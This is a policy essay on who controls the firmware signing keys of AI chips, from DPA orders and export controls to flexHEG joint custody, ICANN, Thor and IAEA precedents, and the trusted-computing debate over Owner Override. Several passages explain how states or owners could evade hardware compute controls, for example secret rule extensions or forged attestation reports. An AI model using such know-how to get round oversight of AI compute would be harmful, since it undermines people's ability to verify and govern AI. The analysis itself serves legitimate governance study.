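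Rozenshtein distinguishes existing products from new ones. Supplying Claude without its contractual restrictions might count as selling an existing product on different terms, and the act's broad language on allocation arguably favors the government in that case. Retraining Claude would look more like making a new product, which is harder to justify. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) are more critical, describing the threat to make a company redesign its product's safety features as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in US history.

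The same distinction gives three levels of demand on a chipmaker:

- An order to deliver a planned security update to the Pentagon first would be on firm ground, because giving priority to defense orders is routine.
- An order to turn on a restriction that the firmware already contains would be open to dispute, like the demand for Claude without its contractual terms.
- An order to write a license check, sign it and install it on customers' chips would be the weakest. The chipmaker doesn't make that product, and the chips belong to other people.

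A government could try to avoid the last problem by writing the firmware itself and asking only for a signature. It could then argue that the company signs firmware every day. The company could reply that it doesn't sign other people's code for its GPUs, and the DPA's regulations normally let a company reject an order for "a service not performed".

A legal challenge might also come too late. Because refusing a DPA order can be a crime, Bullock expected a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. That works for a contract, which a court can cancel. But a firmware signature stays valid after the court rules unless the chipmaker revokes the key or raises the anti-rollback counter on every chip, so the company would need the court's decision before signing.

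Other powers fit less well. The All Writs Act supports a court's existing jurisdiction, so it might help in a criminal case about a smuggled chip but would hardly support a general rule for every data center. Surveillance laws can require secret assistance, but their purpose is to collect communications.

Export controls are a more practical source of pressure, because a chipmaker needs licenses to sell its best products in many countries. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licenses. The government could similarly require a firmware change as a condition of a license, and a company that wanted the sale might never challenge it in court.

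Export controls can also lead a company to refuse to sign updates. After the United States restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, a temporary license let American companies keep supplying updates for phones Huawei had already sold. The license expired in August 2020. These restrictions were public, but the government can also instruct a single company privately. In August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that exporting two of its AI chips to China now required a license. The public found out within days because Nvidia informed its investors.

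The threat of an order may be enough to make a company comply, since Baker notes that potential authority can be "sufficient leverage" without anyone invoking it. In the Anthropic dispute, the administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act within days and instead designated the company a supply chain risk and banned its products across the government. Lawfare considers that step legally flawed. A chipmaker would have to consider this kind of retaliation as well as the order itself.

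### What foreign buyers can infer

A foreign buyer can find out where a chipmaker has its headquarters, staff and largest customers, and therefore which governments have leverage over it. The buyer can learn much less from the company's assurances. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors when Chinese officials questioned it in 2025, but a company under a secret order might have given the same denial.

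Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a chipmaker is under a secret signing order. A company without an order would certainly deny having one, and a company with an order would do so 80% of the time. After hearing a denial, the buyer should still put the chance at about 8%. If the buyer could instead examine a public log that would expose such an order 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 1%.

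A refusal to sign is even harder to interpret, because the buyer, like the chip, can't distinguish it from an outage.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that security mechanisms could lead foreign customers to choose other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Customers who chose Chinese suppliers would depend on companies subject to Chinese law, which may be no improvement unless they trust the Chinese government more than the US government. A large buyer might use both American and Chinese chips so neither government could stop all of them.

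### Defenses against an order

Placing key holders in several countries protects against one government's orders only if that government can't compel enough of them to sign. American courts can order a company to produce things it controls through foreign subsidiaries, so five Nvidia offices in five countries would offer little protection. Holders in the United States, Britain and Australia aren't fully independent either, since the three governments are close intelligence partners with legal powers to compel help in secret.

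Foreign key holders don't help a buyer whose government has lost all access to the chipmaker. They could sign an update but can't write it, and US export rules might prevent the chipmaker from supplying it.

A company can also design its product so that the company can't comply with a government order. Apple did this with Advanced Data Protection, and Telegram did it with secret chats. This protected users' messages but not the companies, which still faced punishment or pressure. Britain's spokesperson told Martin that the notice simply requires Apple to maintain its ability to help, so a government may treat the lack of that ability as the offense.

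The ability to sign is also harder to give up than the ability to decrypt. In 2016 Apple couldn't read the passcode of an iPhone the FBI wanted to unlock, but it could still sign software that would help the FBI guess it. Any chipmaker that can update its firmware without another party's approval is in the same position. To be unable to comply with a signing order, it would need a rule in the hardware that no update can remove or, more practically for most firmware, a required second signature from a party it doesn't control.

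If chips accepted only firmware recorded in a public log, an update secretly ordered for one customer would leave a trace even if the chipmaker had to stay silent. A government could still avoid attention by hiding its change in a routine release for all customers. Having witnesses in other countries check the log would make it harder for a government to force the log's operator to hide an entry.

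A public log of license requests could reveal a signer's refusal, which a log of signatures can't do because a refusal produces no signature. If a data center publicly logged each request and the signer had promised to answer within seven days, anyone could see on the eighth day that a request had gone unanswered. The log wouldn't show whether a government was responsible, but the signer would have to explain the delay or leave other customers to guess the reason.

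## Proposals and precedents for international custody

Governments that can pressure a key holder could also hold the keys jointly, so that none could sign alone. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposed firmware that several parties would renew with shared signatures, and predicted convincing prototypes of such chips by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated a closely related idea, training runs that start only after several parties have signed, as "speculative" and without a prototype. The most detailed plan is still the 2025 version of flexHEG by Aarne and Petrie.

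### Who signs what under flexHEG

The approvers are the states or blocs that must all sign any new rule. The process has five steps:

1. During assembly, the factory loads each approver's public key into the guarantee processor, the second chip that enforces the rules.
2. The approvers negotiate an update, which also states how long it will last.
3. Each approver signs it. The guarantee processor checks the signatures against its stored keys and rejects the update if one is missing.
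4. Owners install the update before the current one expires.
5. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, a smaller share of them, such as a majority, can sign an extension of the current one.

Whoever loads the keys at the factory could load different ones, so custody begins there. Aarne and Petrie suggest having a representative of each major bloc at the factory, sending finished devices to customers at random, and testing perhaps one device in a thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. For 100 compromised devices, it would be about 10%.

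An update can also change who signs the next one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and fewer signatures for adjusting a number within a set range. The list of approvers would need the strictest protection, because otherwise a small group could use a minor update to remove a rival.

Aarne and Petrie also consider adding a ratchet to their basic plan, so that rules could only loosen. The simplest way to do this is to make updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Nobody would have to fear a harsh new rule, and a hold-out couldn't stop anyone's chips. But the approvers couldn't force owners to fix a security flaw, or tighten a limit that proved too generous. The initial rules would therefore have to be very strict, perhaps banning all large computations except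 those on an approved list. A ratchet also doesn't protect against stolen keys, because a thief would want to loosen the rules.

### How approvers could misuse their position

Extensions weaken a hold-out's threat to shut down everyone's chips, but they don't remove it. If there are three approvers and an extension requires two signatures, any two can refuse to sign and make demands of the third.

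If approval must be unanimous, the rules also can't be stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. If each approver has an independent 90% chance of accepting a proposed safety rule, three approvers will all accept it 73% of the time, and nine only 39% of the time. These figures are only illustrative because real governments would bargain, but adding approvers makes it harder to respond to a new danger. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect few approvers, with smaller states perhaps sharing one position as a bloc.

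Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose the current rules expire on June 30 and all the approvers sign stricter ones. One approver secretly signs an extension of the old rules as well and uses it in some of its own data centers. Chips there have no way to detect that a newer update exists. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but brings back the hold-out problem. With five approvers, the trade-off is:

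| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed for a secret extension | Approvers needed to block every extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Attestation would reveal which rules a chip was running, but a state could claim that those chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that it can't sign two conflicting updates. This works only if no other copy of the key exists. A public log would be simpler. If chips accepted only logged extensions, the other approvers would see an extension meant to be secret as soon as it was logged.

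Extensions also only partly solve the problem of an approver that has secretly freed its own chips from the limits. Everyone else's chips keep running, but they remain limited, and lifting the limits requires the cheating approver's signature. Letting all the approvers but one suspend the limits would solve the rest of the problem, but the same majority could then abandon the agreement at any time.

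Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a state would cheat. Let V be the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, c the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first state to cheat wins. The agreement is stable if

V × (1 − c) × w < 1.

With V = 1.5 and c = 0.1, w has to be below 0.74. If an agreement only verifies what each side is doing, both sides can abandon it at once, which keeps w fairly close to 0.5. If chips enforce the rules, the victims first have to free their chips from those controls, which could push w to, say, 0.9. The left side would then be about 1.2, and cheating would be worthwhile. In the model, losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, which makes cheating look less tempting than it probably is.

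Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules. Under a verification agreement, no approver could stop another state's chips. But someone would still have to sign the firmware that produces the evidence, and a state with sole control of signing could falsify that evidence.

### Nine votes, six needed

States could vote on updates instead of requiring unanimity. If an update needs six of nine votes to be signed, three refusals still leave enough votes to pass it, but four block it. In general, when k of n votes are required, blocking takes n − k + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. In this example, a state that relied on their formula and negotiated for three votes would have no veto.

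| Signatures needed, out of nine | Votes needed to block | Most states that can each have a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

If two rival powers each insist on four votes, everyone else shares the ninth. That vote never affects the outcome, because the rivals can pass an update without it, and neither can pass one with only that extra vote. If three powers have three votes each and an update needs seven, all three must agree, as in the approver system.

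Major states have good reason to insist on a veto. Without one, a majority could slow down a type of chip or AI model that mainly one state uses, or threaten to do so until that state shared its technology. A state could divide its votes among several independent representatives. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to make their representatives vote together, but giving each representative a separate key would still help against theft.

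On substantive matters, a United Nations Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. A chip could enforce a similar rule by requiring signatures from all five and from any four of the other ten. But a permanent member can abstain and let a resolution pass. On a chip, an abstention would look the same as a refusal unless the abstaining state also signed something.

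### Licenses that any one government can sign

Operating licenses could follow the opposite rule and require only one government's signature, an option Petrie and colleagues mention. With five governments, a chip would stop only if all five refused to sign. An American refusal wouldn't hurt a Chinese company that could get a Chinese license. If chips needed all five signatures, any one government could stop every chip in the world by refusing.

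The any-one rule protects owners well but restrains governments only weakly, since each can license its own companies and any smuggled chips within its borders. It is also the easiest rule for a thief to exploit, since one stolen key is enough. The scheme would mainly stop chips that no government wants to license, such as those held by terrorists. Limits on what governments themselves do with AI would have to be in the jointly signed rules.

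Requiring only one signature to license a chip also works badly for the "missing chips problem", in which a state reports that some chips have disappeared but may be hiding them in a secret data center. Aarne and Petrie suggest rebuilding confidence by verifiably denying licenses to those chips, but the suspected state could secretly license them itself. Petrie and colleagues note that proving a license doesn't exist is harder than proving that it does. Requiring every government's signature for chips on a list of missing devices would help, provided the chips had to check the list.

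### ICANN's key ceremonies

ICANN's management of the internet's root key is the best-known working example of shared custody. Since 2010, ICANN has held signing ceremonies about four times a year, alternating between Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. The root key signs the working keys that the American company Verisign will use for the next quarter.

At ICANN's key ceremonies, an administrator follows a published script while an internal witness records any departures. The HSMs and the cards that activate them are in separate safes, and different staff members can open each safe. Each site has seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from outside ICANN and live in various countries. Each officer has the key to a deposit box containing activation cards, and at least three officers must take part before the HSM will sign. Seven other volunteers hold parts of the secret that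 protects the backups, and any five can help recover the root key. ICANN streams the ceremonies online, and outside auditors review the process.

The arrangement has survived some practical failures. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone the ceremony for several days because a safe in El Segundo wouldn't open and a locksmith had to drill into it. Two months later, the pandemic prevented most of the officers from traveling. Some sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN staff, who opened the boxes while the officers watched remotely. The staff then produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, to reduce the need for another ceremony during the pandemic.

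The extra signatures worked like the license reserve described earlier. But handing over the deposit-box keys gave one organization temporary possession of all the physical pieces. The officers agreed because they wanted the ceremony to succeed. A state that sent its key to a rival during a crisis would take a much greater risk.

ICANN's officers don't represent governments, and they rarely have a reason to refuse. They check that the staff sign the expected working keys and don't judge whether a new rule is fair. ICANN also can't force resolver operators to accept its decisions, because they can turn off signature checking or choose a different root key, which an AI chip's owner wouldn't be able to do.

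The ceremonies don't show how to escape one government's control, either. Both ceremony sites are in the United States, and ICANN is a California nonprofit. Until 2016, the US Commerce Department also had to authorize changes to the root zone, the internet's top-level directory. Foreign crypto officers can watch for misuse, but they couldn't stop the US government from seizing the equipment.

For AI chips, the most useful part to copy is probably the public creation of the key. If approvers generated their keys in front of representatives from rival states, an approver would find it much harder to keep a secret copy outside the device that numbers its signatures.

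### The two keys for Thor missiles

Britain and the United States shared control of Thor, an American nuclear missile that the Royal Air Force operated from 1959 to 1963. The 60 missiles were based in eastern England. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The two governments had agreed to decide jointly on any launch, so each had a veto.

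The United States supplied the missiles, much as American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Britain could use its key to prevent the Americans from launching them, but it couldn't keep them in service on its own. In 1962 the United States told Britain that it would stop supporting the missiles, and Britain retired them the following year. A foreign government with a second firmware key could likewise block updates, but it would still depend on the chipmaker to write them.

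Thor was an easier case in most other ways. The two countries were close allies, and British crews and American officers worked at the same bases and could watch each other. Thor also needed no regular renewals, so a refusal in peacetime did not stop anything already running.

The precedent of two physical keys also offers little guidance on detecting hidden access. British officers could see when an American turned a key, but a foreign government would need the inspections of designs and factories that Aarne and Petrie recommend to find out whether an American chipmaker has built a way around its signature check.

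### Shared monitoring equipment at nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In the European Union, it often inspects the same plants as Euratom, the EU's own nuclear inspectorate. The two inspectorates share some equipment, such as cameras and seals, instead of installing two sets, but each must still be able to reach its own conclusions.

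A camera can sign its images inside a housing that reveals tampering, so that either inspectorate can check that nobody has replaced them. When inspectors rely on a plant operator's own instrument, a separate device can copy the data close to the sensor and sign the copy before it passes through the operator's computers.

The signatures prove where the data came from but don't control the plant. This makes the equipment much easier for a state to accept than a governance key, and also easier to resist. When Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022, the agency could report the gap in its records but couldn't shut anything down. Ansari, discussing the IAEA as a model for AI, also points out that the agency works with the consent of its member states and can't disable their facilities remotely.

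The closest equivalent for AI chips is a verification agreement in which several governments check signed reports from the same chip. But a nuclear inspectorate can choose a camera from a supplier unconnected to the plant, while an AI chip that reports on itself comes from the company whose product is under inspection. For most advanced chips that company is American, so a Chinese inspector might reasonably doubt the report.

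Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had it too. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude. The second processor would add to the cost, perhaps doubling the overhead from 5% to 10% of a chip's price, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

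### Proposals in 2026

Recent proposals give more detail on controls on computing than on who would hold the keys. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, three include licenses that the firmware checks offline, four require an authority to approve training in advance, and seven include on-site inspectors. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not institutions or sovereignty.

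Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting the power to a monitored building as a last resort. This requires no signing key, but the chips must be in known places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give each country 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Countries would also have to give 14 days' notice before transferring chips. Inspectors could see whether a building was running, but the host government would still control access to it. An enforceable license could work without that access, so states might find it both more useful and more threatening.

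*Beyond Training* (2026), which concerns the use of AI models after training, divides the work between national and international bodies. It rates cryptographic signatures as the strongest tool for an international agreement, because anyone can check them across borders once the parties recognize the signer and its keys. Licensing and off-switches play only a supporting role, since each country would run them under its own law. Governments would share public keys and keep their private keys at home. This is much less ambitious than flexHEG but closer to what governments already do.

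### Chinese views

China has publicly objected to the idea of American control over its chips. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement, which cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and claimed that Nvidia's "remote shutdown" technology was already mature. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator attributed this claim to unnamed American AI experts. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, called the summons consistent with international practice, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

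These statements concern a key that an American company holds. They don't show whether Beijing would accept a chip that also needed a Chinese signature. That requirement would give China a veto, which would address part of the complaint but wouldn't satisfy a regulator who suspected a backdoor that bypassed signatures.

Chinese officials and researchers are more open to verification and coordination. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Five days later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026),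 a paper with Chinese and Western authors, argued that verification could widen the scope for US-Chinese cooperation. Coordinating on risks or checking each other's claims is a much smaller commitment than giving a rival a veto over firmware.

### Could rivals really share a key?

The United States and China, the states that matter most to joint custody, both have reasons to refuse it. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The United States already has leverage over most advanced chips through its companies and export controls, so sharing the keys would mean giving up power. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently behind. If the first set of rules preserved the American lead,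 the United States could use a veto to block any change and keep China in second place.

Critics also doubt that China would comply. The American defense think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent their enforcement, so new AI regulations would restrain the United States more than China.

Supporters reply that enforcement by the chip is meant for countries that don't trust each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes agreeing on warning signs and on brakes that both sides could enforce. A chip that checks signatures applies the same rule in Shanghai and Texas, whatever the local courts do. This answers NIPP's objection only for chips that contain the mechanism. China makes its own AI chips, and inspectors would have to confirm that those contained it too.

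Other proposals aim to make agreement more attractive. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten China's AI progress through trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would start with incentives instead, using development banks or other funds to pay for governed chips in hospitals, schools and farming services. It notes that US export rules have offered approved foreign buyers easier access in return for monitoring since 2007. Such incentives might persuade a country that needs chips, but they would do little to persuade a superpower that can make or buy its own.

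In the flexHEG model, a leading state with an 80% chance of winning a race might still join if it thought the race dangerous enough. With V = 1.5, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above about 17%. The other side could also offer concessions to persuade it. But governments would have to reach similar conclusions about the danger at roughly the same time, and the United States and China currently disagree even about whether global rules are desirable.

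Time is also short. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Meanwhile, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, leaving more governments to persuade. Ansari lists unanswered questions about joint signing, including who would choose the signers and what should happen when one doesn't respond.

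Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave even a working agreement by producing chips without the guarantee processor. They see some value in the delay, which would give other states time to notice and respond. The delay offers the least protection to countries that can't make their own chips, since they would still depend on signatures from the states that could leave.

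## The dispute over owner control of keys

If governments held the signing keys jointly, the chip's owner would still not have one. People have argued since 2002 about whether owners of personal computers should accept not having a key, and enough time has passed to check the early predictions.

Two projects started the dispute. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry group led by Intel, had designed a security chip for PCs, now called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Microsoft was planning Palladium, which would combine a similar chip with changes to Windows and the processor.

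As a TCPA computer starts, its software sends the chip a hash of each component, and the chip stores the results in registers. The owner can then "seal" a file so that the chip releases the file's key only while the registers hold the same values. If a virus altered the operating system, the values would change and the file would stay locked. The chip can also sign the register values and send them to someone else. This is called remote attestation, and Nvidia's GPUs now do it in a similar way. Remote attestation caused most of the dispute over TCPA.

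### The case against trusted computing

In June 2002, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, published *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions*. In the revised version, *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), he argued that trusted computing would move control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. For example, a law firm that had received protected documents from a thousand clients might need a signed certificate from each before it could switch to a rival word processor. A court could also order a software company to delete a document from every computer that held a copy.

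Anderson also worried that remote control of computers could affect war and diplomacy. At a Berlin symposium, he imagined a future American president with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off its PCs. He asked which the Chinese would fear more, and a heckler asked about the button for Europe.

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he predicted that programs would keep downloading new rules from the internet, and that some functions would stop if the owner cut the connection. Aarne and Petrie later proposed a nearly identical mechanism as a safety feature for AI chips.

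Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation made a narrower case in *Trusted Computing* (2003). He welcomed the protected memory, the secure path from the keyboard to a program, and the sealed storage, but objected to attestation. Without attestation, if a bank's website required Microsoft's browser, users of other browsers could make theirs misreport its name. With attestation, the bank would get either the truth or a refusal to answer, and could turn away anyone who refused. Samba, a free program that works with Windows file servers, could be locked out in the same way.

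### The replies from IBM and Microsoft

David Safford of IBM Research, giving his own views in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA/Palladium/DRM* (2002), accused the critics of treating TCPA, Palladium and copy protection as one thing. He pointed out that the TCPA chip only responds to requests and can't stop a program from running, and that the specification contained no list of approved or forbidden software. The owner could disable the chip and, on IBM's machines, unplug it. Its designers hadn't tried to protect it against an owner with laboratory equipment, which Safford took as evidence that they hadn't built it for copy protection.

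Microsoft (2003) promised that owners would be "in complete control" of their machines and that anyone could write software for the new system without Microsoft's approval. It also said it would publish the source code of the trusted parts for review. But it acknowledged that an individual program could require a signed license before running, and that copy-protection systems enforce their rules even when the machine's owner tries to get around them.

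Safford was right about the chip, and Anderson's 2003 revision describes it as a passive monitor. But neither reply addresses Schoen's objection that an owner who can switch attestation off still has a problem if the bank, the employer and the file server all require it.

### Owner Override

Schoen's remedy was to let the owner make the chip sign false attestations. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) described the idea at an early stage. Schoen's later column, *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, specified that an owner who was physically present could tell the chip to sign an attestation "as if" its registers contained values the owner chose.

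Suppose a bank accepts only software with hash A, and the owner has deliberately installed software with hash B. Without the override, the chip signs B and the bank refuses the connection. With it, the owner can enter A, the chip signs A, and the bank can't detect the difference. A virus can't do the same, because it lacks the owner's credentials and can't press a physical button. Attestation would therefore still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge, but the owner could hide deliberate ones.

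Companies could still control their employees' computers, because the companies would own them. But Schoen accepted that nobody could use attestation to trust a computer while distrusting its owner. Online games couldn't use it to catch cheats, and projects that borrow computing power from strangers couldn't use it to check the results.

This case applies to an AI chip with a governance rule. Suppose firmware A has a license check and firmware B does not. A regulator sends the chip a fresh random number and gets back a signed report that it is running A, with a valid chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's root. An honest owner's chip would send that report, and so would the chip of a cheating owner running B. If the regulator believed beforehand that 10% of owners were cheating, it should still believe that afterwards. The random number doesn't help, since the false report comes from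 the genuine chip.

Owner Override wouldn't by itself let an owner install the modified firmware, because the chip would still check the manufacturer's signature at startup. An owner with a firmware key could install it directly. Owner Override would disable the regulator's means of detecting the modified firmware, including the reports the regulator might demand before renewing a license.

Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* endorsed the override, but Schoen wrote that the companies in the Trusted Computing Group, the TCPA's successor, were resisting it. In 2003, a commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society compared the override with a law against misusing attestation. The commentator couldn't decide between them, but suspected that lawyers would prefer the law and technologists the override. For AI chips, a law has a clear advantage because it can restrict what a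 key holder demands without making the chip's reports worthless.

### What the industry built for PCs and phones

Microsoft never released Palladium as planned, and the TPM standard never included Owner Override. The owner of a TPM can clear it, turn it off and create new keys, but can't replace its identity key with a new one certified by the manufacturer. Owners can therefore stop the chip from reporting, but can't change what it reports.

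Anderson thought that the drawbacks of turning the technology off might be intolerable by 2008, but on PCs they weren't. In a 2015 postscript to his essay, Stallman conceded that the TPM had been "a total failure" for enforcing copy protection and called the current version harmless. He reversed himself in 2022, because the newer TPM2 does support remote attestation and Google had a working equivalent on phones. Schoen's example of a bank that rejects unapproved software came true about two decades later, on phones rather than PCs. Some banking apps won't run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, because Google's service reports that the system isn't official.

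UEFI Secure Boot went further than TCPA because it stops unapproved software from starting. For ordinary PCs certified for Windows 8, Microsoft required manufacturers to turn it on and to trust Microsoft's signature. Manufacturers also had to let users add their own signatures and turn the check off. A user can therefore generate a key pair, enroll the public key and sign a boot program with the private one. Cory Doctorow described this kind of choice in *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (Boing Boing, 2012). He contrasted "lockdown", where the machine comes with a list of keys it trusts, with "certainty", where the owner writes the list.

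Microsoft made the opposite rule for Windows 8 devices with ARM processors, including tablets. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 8 Secure Boot ARM Hardware* (2012) quotes the requirement that disabling Secure Boot "MUST NOT be possible" on them. Microsoft also prohibited custom keys. A later version of the rules, discussed on a Fedora mailing list (2020), made custom keys and the ability to disable Secure Boot optional on "locked down platforms". The rules didn't define that term, which seemed to cover only ARM devices.

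Few PC owners enroll their own keys, so most versions of Linux start with shim, a program that Microsoft signs. Ubuntu's *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation* explains that Microsoft also delivers the revocations for these signed programs. A competitor thus controls both signing and revocation, and on the whole it has cooperated. Before its old certificates expired in June 2026, Microsoft gave each approved applicant two signed files, one for the old certificate and one for its replacement.

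The cooperation has had lapses. In 2022 the developer Matthew Garrett found that a new ThinkPad wouldn't start Linux from a USB stick because, by default, its firmware didn't trust the Microsoft certificate for other companies' software (OMG! Linux's *Lenovo's New AMD ThinkPads Only Boot Windows by Default*). Lenovo attributed the setting to a Microsoft requirement, according to OMG! Linux's *Phew, You CAN Use Secure Boot Linux on New Lenovo ThinkPads*. Owners could still run Linux by changing the setting in the firmware menu.

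On a PC, the owner's keys apply only to the software that the startup firmware loads. The manufacturer alone decides who can sign the firmware itself. A governance rule on an AI chip would be in the firmware, so PCs offer no precedent for giving the owner a firmware signing key.

### GPLv3 and locked devices

Anderson had predicted that trusted computing would undermine the General Public License (GPL), under which anyone who distributes modified software must share the source code. Owners would be free to change the code, but their machines wouldn't run the result without a certificate. TiVo's video recorders worked this way. They used Linux and TiVo published its changes, but the recorders wouldn't run any version that TiVo hadn't signed.

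The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman also founded, responded in 2007 with version 3 of the GPL. A company that ships GPLv3 software in a consumer product must give buyers whatever they need to install a modified version, including signing keys where the device requires them. The company may let buyers enroll their own keys instead of giving them its master key. But the Linux kernel stayed on version 2, so the condition doesn't apply to the kernel in phones or servers.

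GPLv3 doesn't require installation keys for equipment sold only for business or industrial use, so a data-center GPU would be exempt even if the GPU's firmware were GPLv3 software. It also exempts software that nobody, including the manufacturer, can replace. Stallman's *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?* uses a similar test, under which users must be able to replace any software that someone else can. A license check in updatable firmware fails that test unless the owner can change it too. A check wired into the silicon, as in Petrie's off-switch, passes, though Stallman would presumably object to the off-switch on other grounds.

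### Inverters and trains that stopped working

Disputes about vendor control don't have to rely on predictions, because some equipment has stopped working after its sale.

In late 2024, owners of solar inverters in the United States found them shut down, with an on-screen message telling them to contact their dealer. The Chinese company Deye had made the inverters, and the American company Sol-Ark sells similar ones under its own name. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye denied controlling the devices remotely. It said that its inverters regularly and automatically check their own authorization, and that its contracts barred distributors from selling these models in the US because they lacked a safety certification. It put the number affected at "a few". Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and, according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA,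 UK and Pakistan*, offered affected households a replacement at a reduced price. BornCity took Sol-Ark's statement to mean that Deye had shut the inverters down over the internet.

The two accounts differ on whether anyone gave an order, but in both, the household lost its inverter because the distributor had broken a rule. This is the closest consumer equivalent to a license check on smuggled chips, and it shows that disabling diverted hardware can harm a holder who didn't divert it.

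A different problem affected Deye's small balcony inverters. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that a firmware update installed itself even where owners had blocked an internet address in their firewalls to prevent it, and that some inverters then stopped producing electricity. Owners who hadn't connected an external relay seemed to be affected most. German rules required the relay, so Deye may well have been enforcing a legitimate safety standard, but owners had no way to try to refuse the update except the firewall block.

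The Polish case involves larger owners. In 2022 several Impuls trains built by Newag wouldn't start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS hired the security group Dragon Sector, which extracted the software from the trains' controllers. Woźniak's *Newag admits*, an article critical of the company, describes the locks the group reported. Some depended on GPS coordinates that matched independent workshops, and others on a train standing still for more than 21 days. One train locked itself every year from November 21 to December 1 and again from December 21 to January 1. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021.

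Newag denies building in any locks. Its spokesperson said in April 2024 that the source code contained no such function, and the company had suggested that competitors or the hackers might have tampered with the software. It then sued SPS and Dragon Sector for about €1.4 million. In its complaint, Newag says the experts installed no modified software. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that SPS was preparing a counterclaim. Poland's computer emergency team considered Dragon Sector's findings trustworthy. Newag's explanations don't account for the dates or the coordinates.

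Dragon Sector unlocked most of the trains by changing stored settings. They didn't modify the software, because the trains would then have needed a new safety certificate before they could run. The date lock on one train couldn't be removed by changing a setting, so they left it in place. If the controllers had accepted only signed settings, Dragon Sector couldn't have removed any of the locks, even though they could have explained how each one worked.

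### From home computers to data centers

Schoen assumed in most of his 2003 case for Owner Override that a computer's owner was also its user. In a data center, a cloud company usually owns the GPU and a customer rents it. Owner Override, which Schoen designed to protect individuals, would let the cloud company fake the attestation report that a customer using confidential computing relies on.

The argument from personal freedom is also weaker for these chips. A limit on cluster size doesn't expose anyone's documents or restrict their choice of browser, and few households own a rack of H100s. Anderson himself mentioned a case for restricting owners, which he credited to Roger Needham, who had run Microsoft's research in Europe: a car's owner shouldn't be able to wind back the odometer before selling it. Petrie's license, which counts clock cycles, works much like an odometer, and it also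 protects people other than the owner.

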